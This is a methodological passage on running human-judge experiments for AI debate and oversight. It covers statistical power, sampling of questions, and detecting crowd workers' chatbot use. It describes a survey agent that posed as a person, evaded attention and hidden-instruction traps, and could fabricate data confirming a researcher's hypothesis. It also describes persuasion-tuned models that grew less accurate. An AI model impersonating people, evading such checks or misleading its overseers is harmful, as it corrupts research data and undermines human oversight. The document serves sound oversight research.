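*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* does not report that direct test for its human judges, even in the detailed appendix, but the published figures allow a rough one. After the intervention, 53 of 92 people were right with debate and 39 of 80 with consultancy, a difference of 8.9 points with a 95% interval from −6 to 24. Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives a difference of 18.8 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36. The second difference is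 larger because the debate group happened to start ten points lower, and comparing changes counts that gap in debate's favor.

Another 232 people in the study read the same kind of debate before going on to a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one experiment and 3.8 in the other, compared with 16.3 in the main group. Across all 324 debate readers, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller than the main group's, but it is based on many more people and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The combined group also started much closer to the consultancy group than the main debate group did, and finished 9.9 points above it, with an interval from −2 to 22. Debate is probably better than this form of consultancy, but the study doesn't establish this. Pay also averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate group, so the participants may not have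 been equally motivated.

The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two things are equal. After the debate, the researchers asked 89 other people a related question instead of the one the AIs had debated. These people scored 58.4%, almost the same as the main group, and the researchers suggest that the benefit carried over. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, and 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, so the benefit may have carried over in full or hardly at all.

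### Debate mostly protects right answers

An overall change in accuracy reflects both people who correct a mistake and people who abandon a right answer. Using the percentages in both papers to separate these two groups gives much the same result for two quite different subjects.

| Outcome | COVID-19, debate | COVID-19, consultancy | Discoveries, debate | Discoveries, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
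| Started wrong, ended right | 45% | 46% | 35% | 41% |
| Started right, ended wrong | 15% | 31% | 16% | 44% |

Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one at least as often after consultancy as after debate, but far fewer judges abandoned a right answer after debate. This makes sense because someone always argues for the right answer in a debate, while nobody does in half of the consultancies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges whose first verdict was correct kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued against it.

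People do correct their judgments through debate, but these studies found no evidence that they do so more often than after talking with one persuasive AI. For oversight, protecting correct judgments may matter more than correcting wrong ones, because a supervisor who already suspects that something is wrong with an AI's work should be hard to talk out of it.

### Votes and discussions

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also looks at whether several judges do better than one. The researchers sorted 216 people who had judged debates without conferring into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted in proportion to each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which was the highest final accuracy in any of the human experiments.

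The gain of 19 points somewhat overstates the benefit of voting. Scored individually, the same 216 people improved by 13 points, and a majority vote amplifies whichever way individuals lean. Among all the debate readers, 59% were right, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 63% by majority vote, which is about the final score. Voting still looks like an easy way to improve accuracy, as long as the debate has first brought individuals above 50%.

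In two experiments, discussion raised participants' confidence by about 5 points without noticeably improving their accuracy. In one, small groups chatted online for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the other, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite sides, without being told who the other participants were. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that chance could easily explain. These were short conversations among strangers, and longer ones might do better.

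### Confidence and calibration

A study that records only whether verdicts are right or wrong can't detect that kind of result. A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Suppose two judges each get 60 of 100 verdicts right, but one always claims to be 60% sure and the other 95% sure. If a developer gets a second opinion on every verdict below 80% confidence, this will cover all 40 of the first judge's mistakes and none of the second judge's.

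The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The judge who says 60% scores 0.24 and the one who says 95% scores 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). If the researchers calculated it in the usual way, judges scored worse after consultancy than if they had given every claim a 50% chance of being true, which would score 0.25. Judges were overconfident after both, but less so after debate.

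The discoveries study found something similar. On a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"), average confidence in consultancy rose from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose. Ratings on this scale are not quite probabilities, but a 16-point rise in confidence with no gain in accuracy is still a bad sign.

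People's confidence after reading a debate was some guide to whether they were right. Overall, 61.3% of their verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who relied on them alone would need another way to settle the remaining questions.

### Why reading both sides helped in some studies

In the COVID-19 study, people were more accurate and better calibrated after hearing two AIs argue than after hearing one. In the preliminary experiment in *Confirmation bias*, reading arguments for both sides did not improve overall accuracy and made calibration worse. The most likely explanation is that the single AI was right half the time in the COVID-19 study and three quarters of the time in the other. Hearing an opposing case makes people less sure of what an AI says, which improves their calibration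 if the AI is often wrong and harms it if the AI is usually right.

The COVID-19 data show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Judges were right in 84% of consultancies in which the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those in which it did not. With an even mix, this gives the reported 60%, ten points below debate. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and judges had behaved the same way, judges would have scored 72% with consultancy, compared with 70% for debate and 75% for always deferring to the consultant. Debate would then have ranked last instead of first. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, so this is only a rough guide.

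Other differences may have contributed. The COVID-19 debaters had reference sources to cite, replied to each other over three rounds and took questions from the judge. In the preliminary experiment, an older model wrote one argument for each side, with no replies, and participants could not look anything up. A better test would randomly assign people to debate, assigned consultancy or open consultancy, with the same questions, model and sources. If debate beat assigned consultancy but not open consultancy, it would be useful mainly as protection against an AI that is often wrong or is trying to mislead, and would add little for a developer who already had good reason to trust the AI's answers.

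## How many participants, and how many test questions

Researchers can test whether debate beats open consultancy by randomly assigning judges to one or the other and comparing how many reach the right verdict. Luck alone will separate the two groups by a few percentage points, so the study needs enough judges to distinguish a real difference from luck. Researchers usually aim for statistical power of at least 80%, meaning at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

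### Comparing two accuracies

Suppose two groups each have n judges who give one verdict each, and the groups' true accuracies are p1 and p2. The standard error, which is how far the measured difference in accuracy typically falls from the true difference, is √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n). At the usual 5% level, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

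If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the study would detect it only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to come out too low as too high. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For accuracies of 60% and 70%, the required sample size is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 judges per group. For 60% and 65%, it is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 per group.

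| True accuracies | Judges per group | Judges in total |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 79 | 158 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | 706 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 | about 2,940 |
| 60% and 62% | about 9,320 | about 18,640 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judges, because the formula divides by the difference squared. The rule that studies of ratings need 16/d² people per group comes from the same calculation, since 2 × 7.84 is about 16.

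Most studies of debate have been too small to detect moderate differences between protocols. The main comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With that many judges, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 21 points in final accuracy, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller gap.

### Does a protocol help some people more than others?

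A developer may also want to know whether debate helps novices more than experts. Measuring such a difference between two effects, which statisticians call an interaction, takes many more people than measuring a single effect. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

Suppose N judges take part, half with debate and half with open consultancy, and single verdicts have a standard deviation of σ. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people, and its standard error is 2σ/√N. Now suppose half the judges in each group are novices and half are experts. The interaction is the novices' gain from debate minus the experts' gain. It combines four averages, each from N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Detecting an interaction the same size as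 the overall effect therefore takes four times as many judges in total, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

In these examples, debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on average, which takes 706 judges to detect.

| Novices gain | Experts gain | Difference | Judges needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | about 700 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 10 points | about 2,820 |
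| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | about 11,300 |

Gelman treats the last pattern as a sensible default, because a treatment that works usually works on most people to a similar degree. He acknowledges that this is an assumption. The assumption may be too pessimistic for debate, because debate can hardly help experts on questions they would have answered correctly without it.

If researchers recruit just enough people for 80% power to detect the overall effect, they have only 10% power to detect an interaction half as large. Any interaction they find is likely to be greatly exaggerated, because only an overestimate can reach significance. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect.

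The arithmetic is similar for a follow-up study. The statistics blog Data Colada gives the example of a first study with 100 participants and a second that adds a condition expected to shrink the effect by 70%. The second study needs 800 participants to have the same power as the first. The blog suggests that many published interactions looked convincing only because researchers tried several ways of splitting the data until one gave a significant result. Preregistration, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, makes this harder to do unnoticed.

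### Several verdicts from one person

Researchers can recruit fewer people if each one judges several debates. But a careful judge will do well on most of them and a careless one will do badly, so ten verdicts from one person provide less information than ten verdicts from ten people. If each person gives m verdicts and the correlation between two verdicts by one person is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many verdicts as it would if each came from a different person. Statisticians call this multiplier the design effect.

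If judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 points, ρ is about 0.1. With ten verdicts each, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Comparing 60% with 70% then takes about 670 verdicts per group instead of 353, but only 67 people per group. Collecting more verdicts from each person reduces the number of people needed only up to a point, because one person's verdicts never provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones, or ten when ρ is 0.1.

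*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a note on the traditions of experimental psychology, concludes that adding people increases power more than adding trials does. But people who need a lot of training are expensive to add. If recruiting and training a judge costs F and each verdict costs v, the cheapest design has about √[(F/v) × (1 − ρ)/ρ] verdicts per person. When ρ is 0.1, that is six verdicts from an expert who costs $400 to recruit and train and $100 per verdict, and about two from a crowd worker whose recruitment and training cost half as much as one verdict.

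The design effect matters less if every judge uses both protocols, because a judge's general ability then raises or lowers both scores alike. The remaining uncertainty comes from how much the benefit of a protocol varies between judges. But judges may carry over what they learn from one protocol to the next.

### Why more people cannot make up for few questions

A protocol's effect also varies between questions. Debate might add 25 points on a question that one good quote can settle, and subtract 5 on a question with a memorable argument for the wrong answer. If the effect has a standard deviation of τ between questions, a study with k randomly chosen questions will typically miss the average effect by τ/√k, however many people take part. Extra judges make the estimate for those k questions more precise, but they can't show whether the questions were typical.

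If τ is 10 points, this error is 5 points with 4 questions and 1 point with 100. Suppose there are two groups of 500 judges, each judge gives one verdict, and the groups are 60% and 70% accurate. The limited number of judges adds an error of about 3 points, so the combined error is 5.8 points with 4 questions and 3.2 with 100. Doubling the number of judges would only reduce the four-question study's error to 5.4 points.

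*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that as the number of participants grows, power usually approaches a ceiling below 100%, which may be low if there are few test items. In the example with four questions, a protocol with a true average benefit of 10 points would reach significance at most about half the time. If the true benefit were 5 points, the ceiling would be about 17%, and reaching 80% power would take at least 32 questions.

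Standard analyses usually ignore this, because they treat the participants as a sample from a larger population but the questions as fixed. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, by the same three researchers, warns that this can seriously bias tests of an effect. They also argue, in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, that a replication should use new questions as well as new participants, and often more questions than the original. If the questions are reused, a quirk in them could produce the same result twice.

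The number of questions can also be misleading if some of them are related. The study of scientific discoveries used 100 pairs of statements, ten about each of ten discoveries. If debate's effects on two pairs about the same discovery have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 100 pairs give about as much information as 27 unrelated ones. That is still much more informative than ten pairs about one discovery.

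Spreading a fixed number of verdicts over more questions reduces the error from the choice of questions without adding to the error from the judges. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that collecting one human rating per document gave more stable results than collecting two ratings per document for half as many documents.

The number of participants and test questions needed depends on what researchers want to measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to compare two models with human judgments. It found that adding ratings per item helped most on two measures, while adding items helped most on a third. Even with 1,000 items, one of the measures needed at least 25 raters to separate the models. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*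 (2026), the best number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation accounted for how each rater behaves across items.

These results probably differ because some measures require a good estimate of what people think about each item. Researchers running an oversight experiment already know the right answers, so one or two verdicts per question are enough to estimate average accuracy. They need more verdicts per question to find the questions that mislead nearly everyone.

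### What 369 judges and four stories could show

Liu and colleagues detected an overall effect of rhetorical devices but no significant effect of any single device, and the size of their study explains both results. The 95% interval for the overall effect was 2.9 to 14.2 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. The study therefore had 80% power to detect an overall effect of about 8 points (2.8 standard errors), slightly less than the 8.6 points they observed.

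With about 80 judges per device, the standard error for a single device was nearly 6 points. A device with a true effect of 8.6 points would have had only about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, so the four null results are very weak evidence that any device is harmless. Detecting an 8.6-point effect for each device would take roughly 280 judges per device, before any correction for running four tests. Finding out which device works best would take even more judges. The largest gap between two estimates was 4 points, and detecting a true gap of that size would take about 2,500 per device.

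The four stories are a bigger problem. The main analysis had no term for the story, so its interval reflects chance differences between participants but not the choice of stories. If the effect varied between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would widen to roughly −3 to 20. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would run from about 1 to 16. Nobody knows the true standard deviation, and four stories are too few to estimate it well. The result is good evidence about these stories, but a follow-up with 40 new stories would be more informative than one with thousands more people reading the same four.

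### When success is rarer than expected

To use the formula, you have to guess the accuracy or success rate in each group, and a bad guess can leave a carefully planned study too small. This happened in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Unlike studies of oversight, this trial tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused, which matters to developers and governments worried about biological weapons.

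The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and current language models. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

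The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, of 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula for two accuracies, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as took part.

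Counting partial progress was more informative. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results across tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a significant main result would be. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, at least for models from mid-2025. Oversight experiments could similarly get more information from each judge by asking for a probability instead of only a verdict.

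### An experiment with 77,000 people

Some tasks allow very large experiments on people and AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three preregistered studies. Language models tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

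With so many people, the researchers could measure effects they would have missed in a study of normal size. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. They could also detect interactions, such as this instruction helping some models more than others.

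The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points, a result directly relevant to training with human feedback. The false claims may have been a side effect, since telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

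Several features kept the cost down:

- An AI was available to talk to each participant at any time, so nobody had to hire or schedule human partners.
- Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants needed no special knowledge or long training.
- The main outcome was the participant's own opinion, so the researchers did not need a correct answer for any of the 707 issues.
- Measuring opinions beforehand made the estimates more precise. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the first reduces the number of people needed by about 80%.
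- A language model checked the 466,769 factual claims, and two professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample of 198 messages to validate its ratings.

The study included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, totaling roughly 13,700 hours. Hong and colleagues' 153 participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total. An oversight experiment can copy the persuasion study's AI partner, short sessions and first measurement, but it also needs an answer key.

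### What a study of 3,000 people would cost

With 3,000 people, researchers could detect a difference between 60% and 65% accuracy, or find out whether debate helps one kind of judge ten percentage points more than another. Liu and colleagues paid crowd workers $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict, and excluded about 8% of submissions. At that exclusion rate, researchers would need to pay about 3,250 people to keep 3,000, which would cost about $15,600 if 60% of verdicts are correct. A recruitment platform fee of one third would raise the total to about $21,000.

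Experts cost far more. At $100 for a one-hour session, plus a third more for recruitment, 3,000 experts would cost $400,000. Many specialties don't have 3,000 people willing to take part, so a realistic study would ask fewer experts for several verdicts each. With 300 experts, ten verdicts each and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 verdicts would give about the same statistical precision as 1,580 independent ones.

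If specialists spend four hours writing and checking each question at $100 an hour, 100 questions cost $40,000, nearly twice as much as the 3,000 crowd workers. If a study saved money by writing only four questions, recruiting more people could not make up for the missing ones.

Detecting a five-point interaction would raise the number of judges needed to about 11,300. At the rates above, paying them would cost about $78,000 for crowd workers or $1.5 million for experts. Neither figure includes researchers' salaries or the cost of running the models.

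## Recruiting judges and making sure they are people

Most research teams can afford thousands of judges only if they recruit crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). But crowd workers may judge differently from the people who will supervise an AI in practice. Researchers also can't see who is answering, or whether it is a person.

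### Whom a result is about

The right participants depend on who will do the judging outside the experiment. To find out whether flattery makes users less willing to apologize, researchers need ordinary users. To find out whether ratings reward a confident tone, they should recruit trained raters, because comparing answers all day might weaken or strengthen that bias. A test of whether auditors catch sabotage in an AI's research needs people who could do the research themselves. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for comparing two protocols on hidden-text questions, which require no special knowledge.

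Researchers also change the population when they keep only the best judges from a pilot, as Parrish and colleagues did, or exclude people who know too much, as Bowman and colleagues did. Both decisions were sensible, but a developer who hires whoever applies should not expect the accuracy of hand-picked judges.

The supply of experts limits the size of a study, because some must write the answer key and others must judge, and nobody can do both for the same question. Suppose 100 specialists agree to judge, half using each of two protocols, and each gives ten verdicts. If the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.1, the study can reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more between the protocols, and a small field may have no more specialists to recruit.

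Experts also disagree with one another. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, cite two studies of AI-written summaries in which researchers agreed in only 60% and 73% of cases. They suggest refining the rating criteria until experts agree well enough, and only then hiring other raters.

### How much judgments differ between people

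On questions of value, the result depends heavily on who takes part. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples chosen to resemble each country's census population. Participants talked to 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject, and rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

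The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among people in the US, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since different random samples of 100 people often ranked different models first. But preferences among the answers also varied between people who asked the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

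Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 chose worse models more often than groups of 100 did. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 white people chose models that were slightly better for the population on average than those chosen by representative groups, but worse for people who were not white, which a developer looking only at average satisfaction would have missed. Even the most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among the four or fewer on offer.

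These findings are about preferences, and accuracy on factual questions may vary less. In the survey before the conversations, most participants agreed that factual answers were important but split widely on whether an AI should reflect their values. This is some reason to think that results from experiments with an answer key will carry over between countries better than ratings of controversial answers. PRISM can't confirm this, because it did not measure accuracy and all its participants spoke English. People who read a debate in a second language may be more easily misled by needless jargon.

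### Pay, practice and time

Bonuses for correct verdicts, which are meant to make judges careful, are usually too small to pay for much care. Liu and colleagues offered $0.50. Suppose five more minutes of reading would raise a judge's chance of being right from 60% to 70%. The judge would earn an average of five cents for those five minutes, or $0.60 an hour. To match the study's basic rate of $18 an hour, the bonus would have to be $15.

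A small bonus may still help by showing participants that accuracy matters. Oversight experiments provide little direct evidence of this, because *Confirmation bias* introduced its bonus together with new instructions. Hagendorff and Fabi cite a 2011 study in which higher pay did not necessarily improve motivation, and they recommend telling raters how their work contributes to alignment research.

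They also warn that people paid per item may rush and overlook errors. A strict time limit can have the same effect, and it also prevents judges from checking evidence, which the protocol may be meant to help them do. The limit should be close to the time a real supervisor would have.

For training, Hagendorff and Fabi propose practice items with feedback after each one. Raters would start the real task only after rating at least ten items acceptably, which could mean within one point of the experts on a six-point scale. Later, researchers would slip in items that experts had already rated, to identify raters who had stopped paying attention. The proposal is untested. A drawback for oversight research is that judges who practice on one kind of misleading argument will probably do well against that kind in the experiment but may do no better than anyone else against a new kind.

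A judge who takes part once is like a user who meets a persuasive AI for the first time. A professional overseer would read such arguments every day and might learn the tricks, get bored, or come to trust the AI too much. Only a study that follows the same judges for weeks can show which of these happens. But if judges in such a study improve by half a point a week and one protocol starts 16 weeks after the other, practice alone gives the later one an eight-point advantage. Assigning protocols at random within each week avoids this problem. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy months after debate, and judges still did worse with it, so practice is unlikely to explain debate's lead. Judges should get no feedback in the final weeks, since real overseers will often get none.

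### Participants who ask a chatbot

Suppose people are right 55% of the time unaided and 70% of the time with a protocol's help, and a chatbot is right 95% of the time. If 30% of the unaided group secretly ask the chatbot, that group will score 67%, and the protocol's 15-point benefit will look like 3 points. If only 1% ask, it will look like 14.6 points. This can also happen in hidden-text experiments, because a chatbot that doesn't know the story can still read the debate and pick a winner. The researchers would then be studying a model judge without knowing it.

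Early studies suggested that crowd workers often used language models to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 MTurk workers to summarize medical abstracts. Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and on summaries by ChatGPT, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the new summaries came from a language model, depending on the threshold. About a month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third of the summaries were synthetic. Both studies used a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

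The current rate across all kinds of studies is far lower. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to 712,930 study submissions. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of these. The rate did not rise detectably in more than three years, so the 2023 rate was probably higher because it came from a single task that was tempting to do with ChatGPT, not from the full range of work on Prolific.

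Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 5% of them made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without that 5%, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%. Platforms could therefore prevent many of these submissions by tracking workers across studies, if they could identify the frequent users. Workers currently have little reason to stop, since they were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions were known to forbid AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay.

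An oversight experiment should probably expect more than 1%. About half of the assisted submissions used ChatGPT for knowledge or reasoning, which these experiments test, and assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Sehgal and colleagues also couldn't see workers' use of other chatbots, which most of them used too. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who may cheat more than the average worker.

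Chatbot use can differ greatly between recruitment platforms. In a mid-2025 survey about drones, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) found signs of it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They could not confirm individual cases with certainty, but detection errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Software that takes the whole survey

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes surveys on its own. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, posed as a person with an invented age, income, education and home state, and kept its answers consistent with one another. It paused as if reading, moved the mouse and typed with plausible mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. When a question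 told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

Westwood also found that the agent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it. In an oversight experiment, this could make a useless protocol look effective, which may be worse than the noise that random answers would add.

The study showed what is possible but did not show how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that taking a single survey is much easier than staying on a platform, where an agent also needs a believable account history and must pass checks on its device and its behavior across studies. They add that nobody can reproduce Westwood's results because he withheld his code. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise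 the company.

The same conflict of interest affects some of the evidence on how common agents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

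In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests for AI agents, which they first tried on 211 people in person. They kept the five tests that those people almost always passed and commercial AI agents often failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on MTurk. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. A failure doesn't prove that software took the survey, since a person who pastes in text can fail too.

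The tests caught every agent that worked alone, except one whose designer had studied the tests beforehand. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1. For now, the cost discourages people from using such an agent in low-paying surveys, but it wouldn't in a study that pays experts $100 a session.

Surveys with an open link are the most exposed to fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that collected 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them.

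### What each defense misses

| Defense | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised session, in person or by video | Staff time for every participant | Very little, but people may judge differently when someone is watching |
| Identity check | Low for researchers if the platform does it | Real people who ask a chatbot or sell their accounts |
| Record of typing and pasting | Some programming, and consent to the recording | Answers that take one click, and text retyped from another device |
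| Hidden instructions that only software reads | Very low | Chatbot use on another device, and agents that recognize the trap |
| Request not to use AI | Almost nothing | Anyone willing to ignore it |

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, consider live supervised sessions the most reliable option and the most demanding for staff. Watching 3,000 people one at a time for 15 minutes each would take 750 hours. It would take less time to supervise a random 200 of them and compare their accuracy with everyone else's. With samples of that size, the comparison would reliably detect only a gap of ten percentage points or more, but that is enough to catch cheating on the scale of the 30% example.

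An identity check at sign-up does not show who is using the account a year later, so a study that depends on expertise should check again at the start of the session. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, found people trading MTurk worker IDs on Facebook. He also investigated MTurk accounts whose answers looked automated. When his team showed these respondents pictures of objects, 96% used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, and video interviews confirmed that they were real people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI agents.

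Typing records were the most effective single test in Zhang and colleagues' study. But a judge in an oversight experiment might type nothing and just click on an answer, and about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included clicked answers. Prolific's detector for chatbot use covers only open-ended questions. Researchers can ask judges to type a reason for their verdict, which gives them some text to examine, though a participant could still take the verdict from a chatbot and make up the reason.

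Directly asking people not to use a chatbot, while also making the text hard to copy, reduced estimated chatbot use from 27.6% to about 16% in a 2023 experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues with 720 people on Prolific. Asking for a summary "in your own words" did little. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best signs of cheating. Asking people afterwards whether they used a chatbot is unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 participants whom the strongest evidence identified as chatbot users admitted it.

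In some studies, participants' use of AI need not be a problem. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* raises the question of when it should count as a normal part of how people answer. Real overseers will probably use a chatbot while they work, so to test whether a protocol helps them, researchers can give every participant the same chatbot and record how they use it. To measure unaided judgment, researchers still need to prevent outside help.

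### Duties to participants

Researchers who suspect a participant of cheating have to decide whether to pay. Xu and Malkin told people in advance that they would record their typing and mouse movements, and paid everyone regardless of suspicion. Paying everyone does nothing to discourage cheating, but withholding pay would penalize honest people who are wrongly flagged. At the 2.4% failure rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in person, that would be 72 people in a study of 3,000 honest participants. Researchers can pay everyone and still exclude suspicious responses from the analysis under a preregistered rule.

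Before a university study begins, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, normally reviews its risks, what participants will be told and whether they can leave freely. Oversight experiments seldom require the researchers themselves to lie. They can tell participants at the start that the AI may defend a false answer, without saying when, and ask for their consent. US federal rules exempt some brief, harmless experiments from full review, but when researchers mislead participants about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand to being misled.

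Debriefing means explaining afterwards what the study did and correcting anything false. It matters little if someone leaves with the wrong culprit in an invented detective story. But in the COVID-19 study, 31% of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after talking to a single AI consultant, and some of the claims in that study were about protection from infection. Participants in such a study should get the correct answer and the evidence for it.

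Correcting a false belief may not be enough to remove it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people made-up scores for how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after learning that the scores were made up, people still partly relied on them when rating their own ability. The effect mostly disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such beliefs persist. Researchers can include that explanation in the debriefing, then ask the original question again to check whether the false belief is gone. They should also send the debriefing to people who quit halfway. A study that waits a week to see whether persuasion lasts leaves false beliefs uncorrected for that week, which is easier to justify when they concern a detective story than a medical claim.

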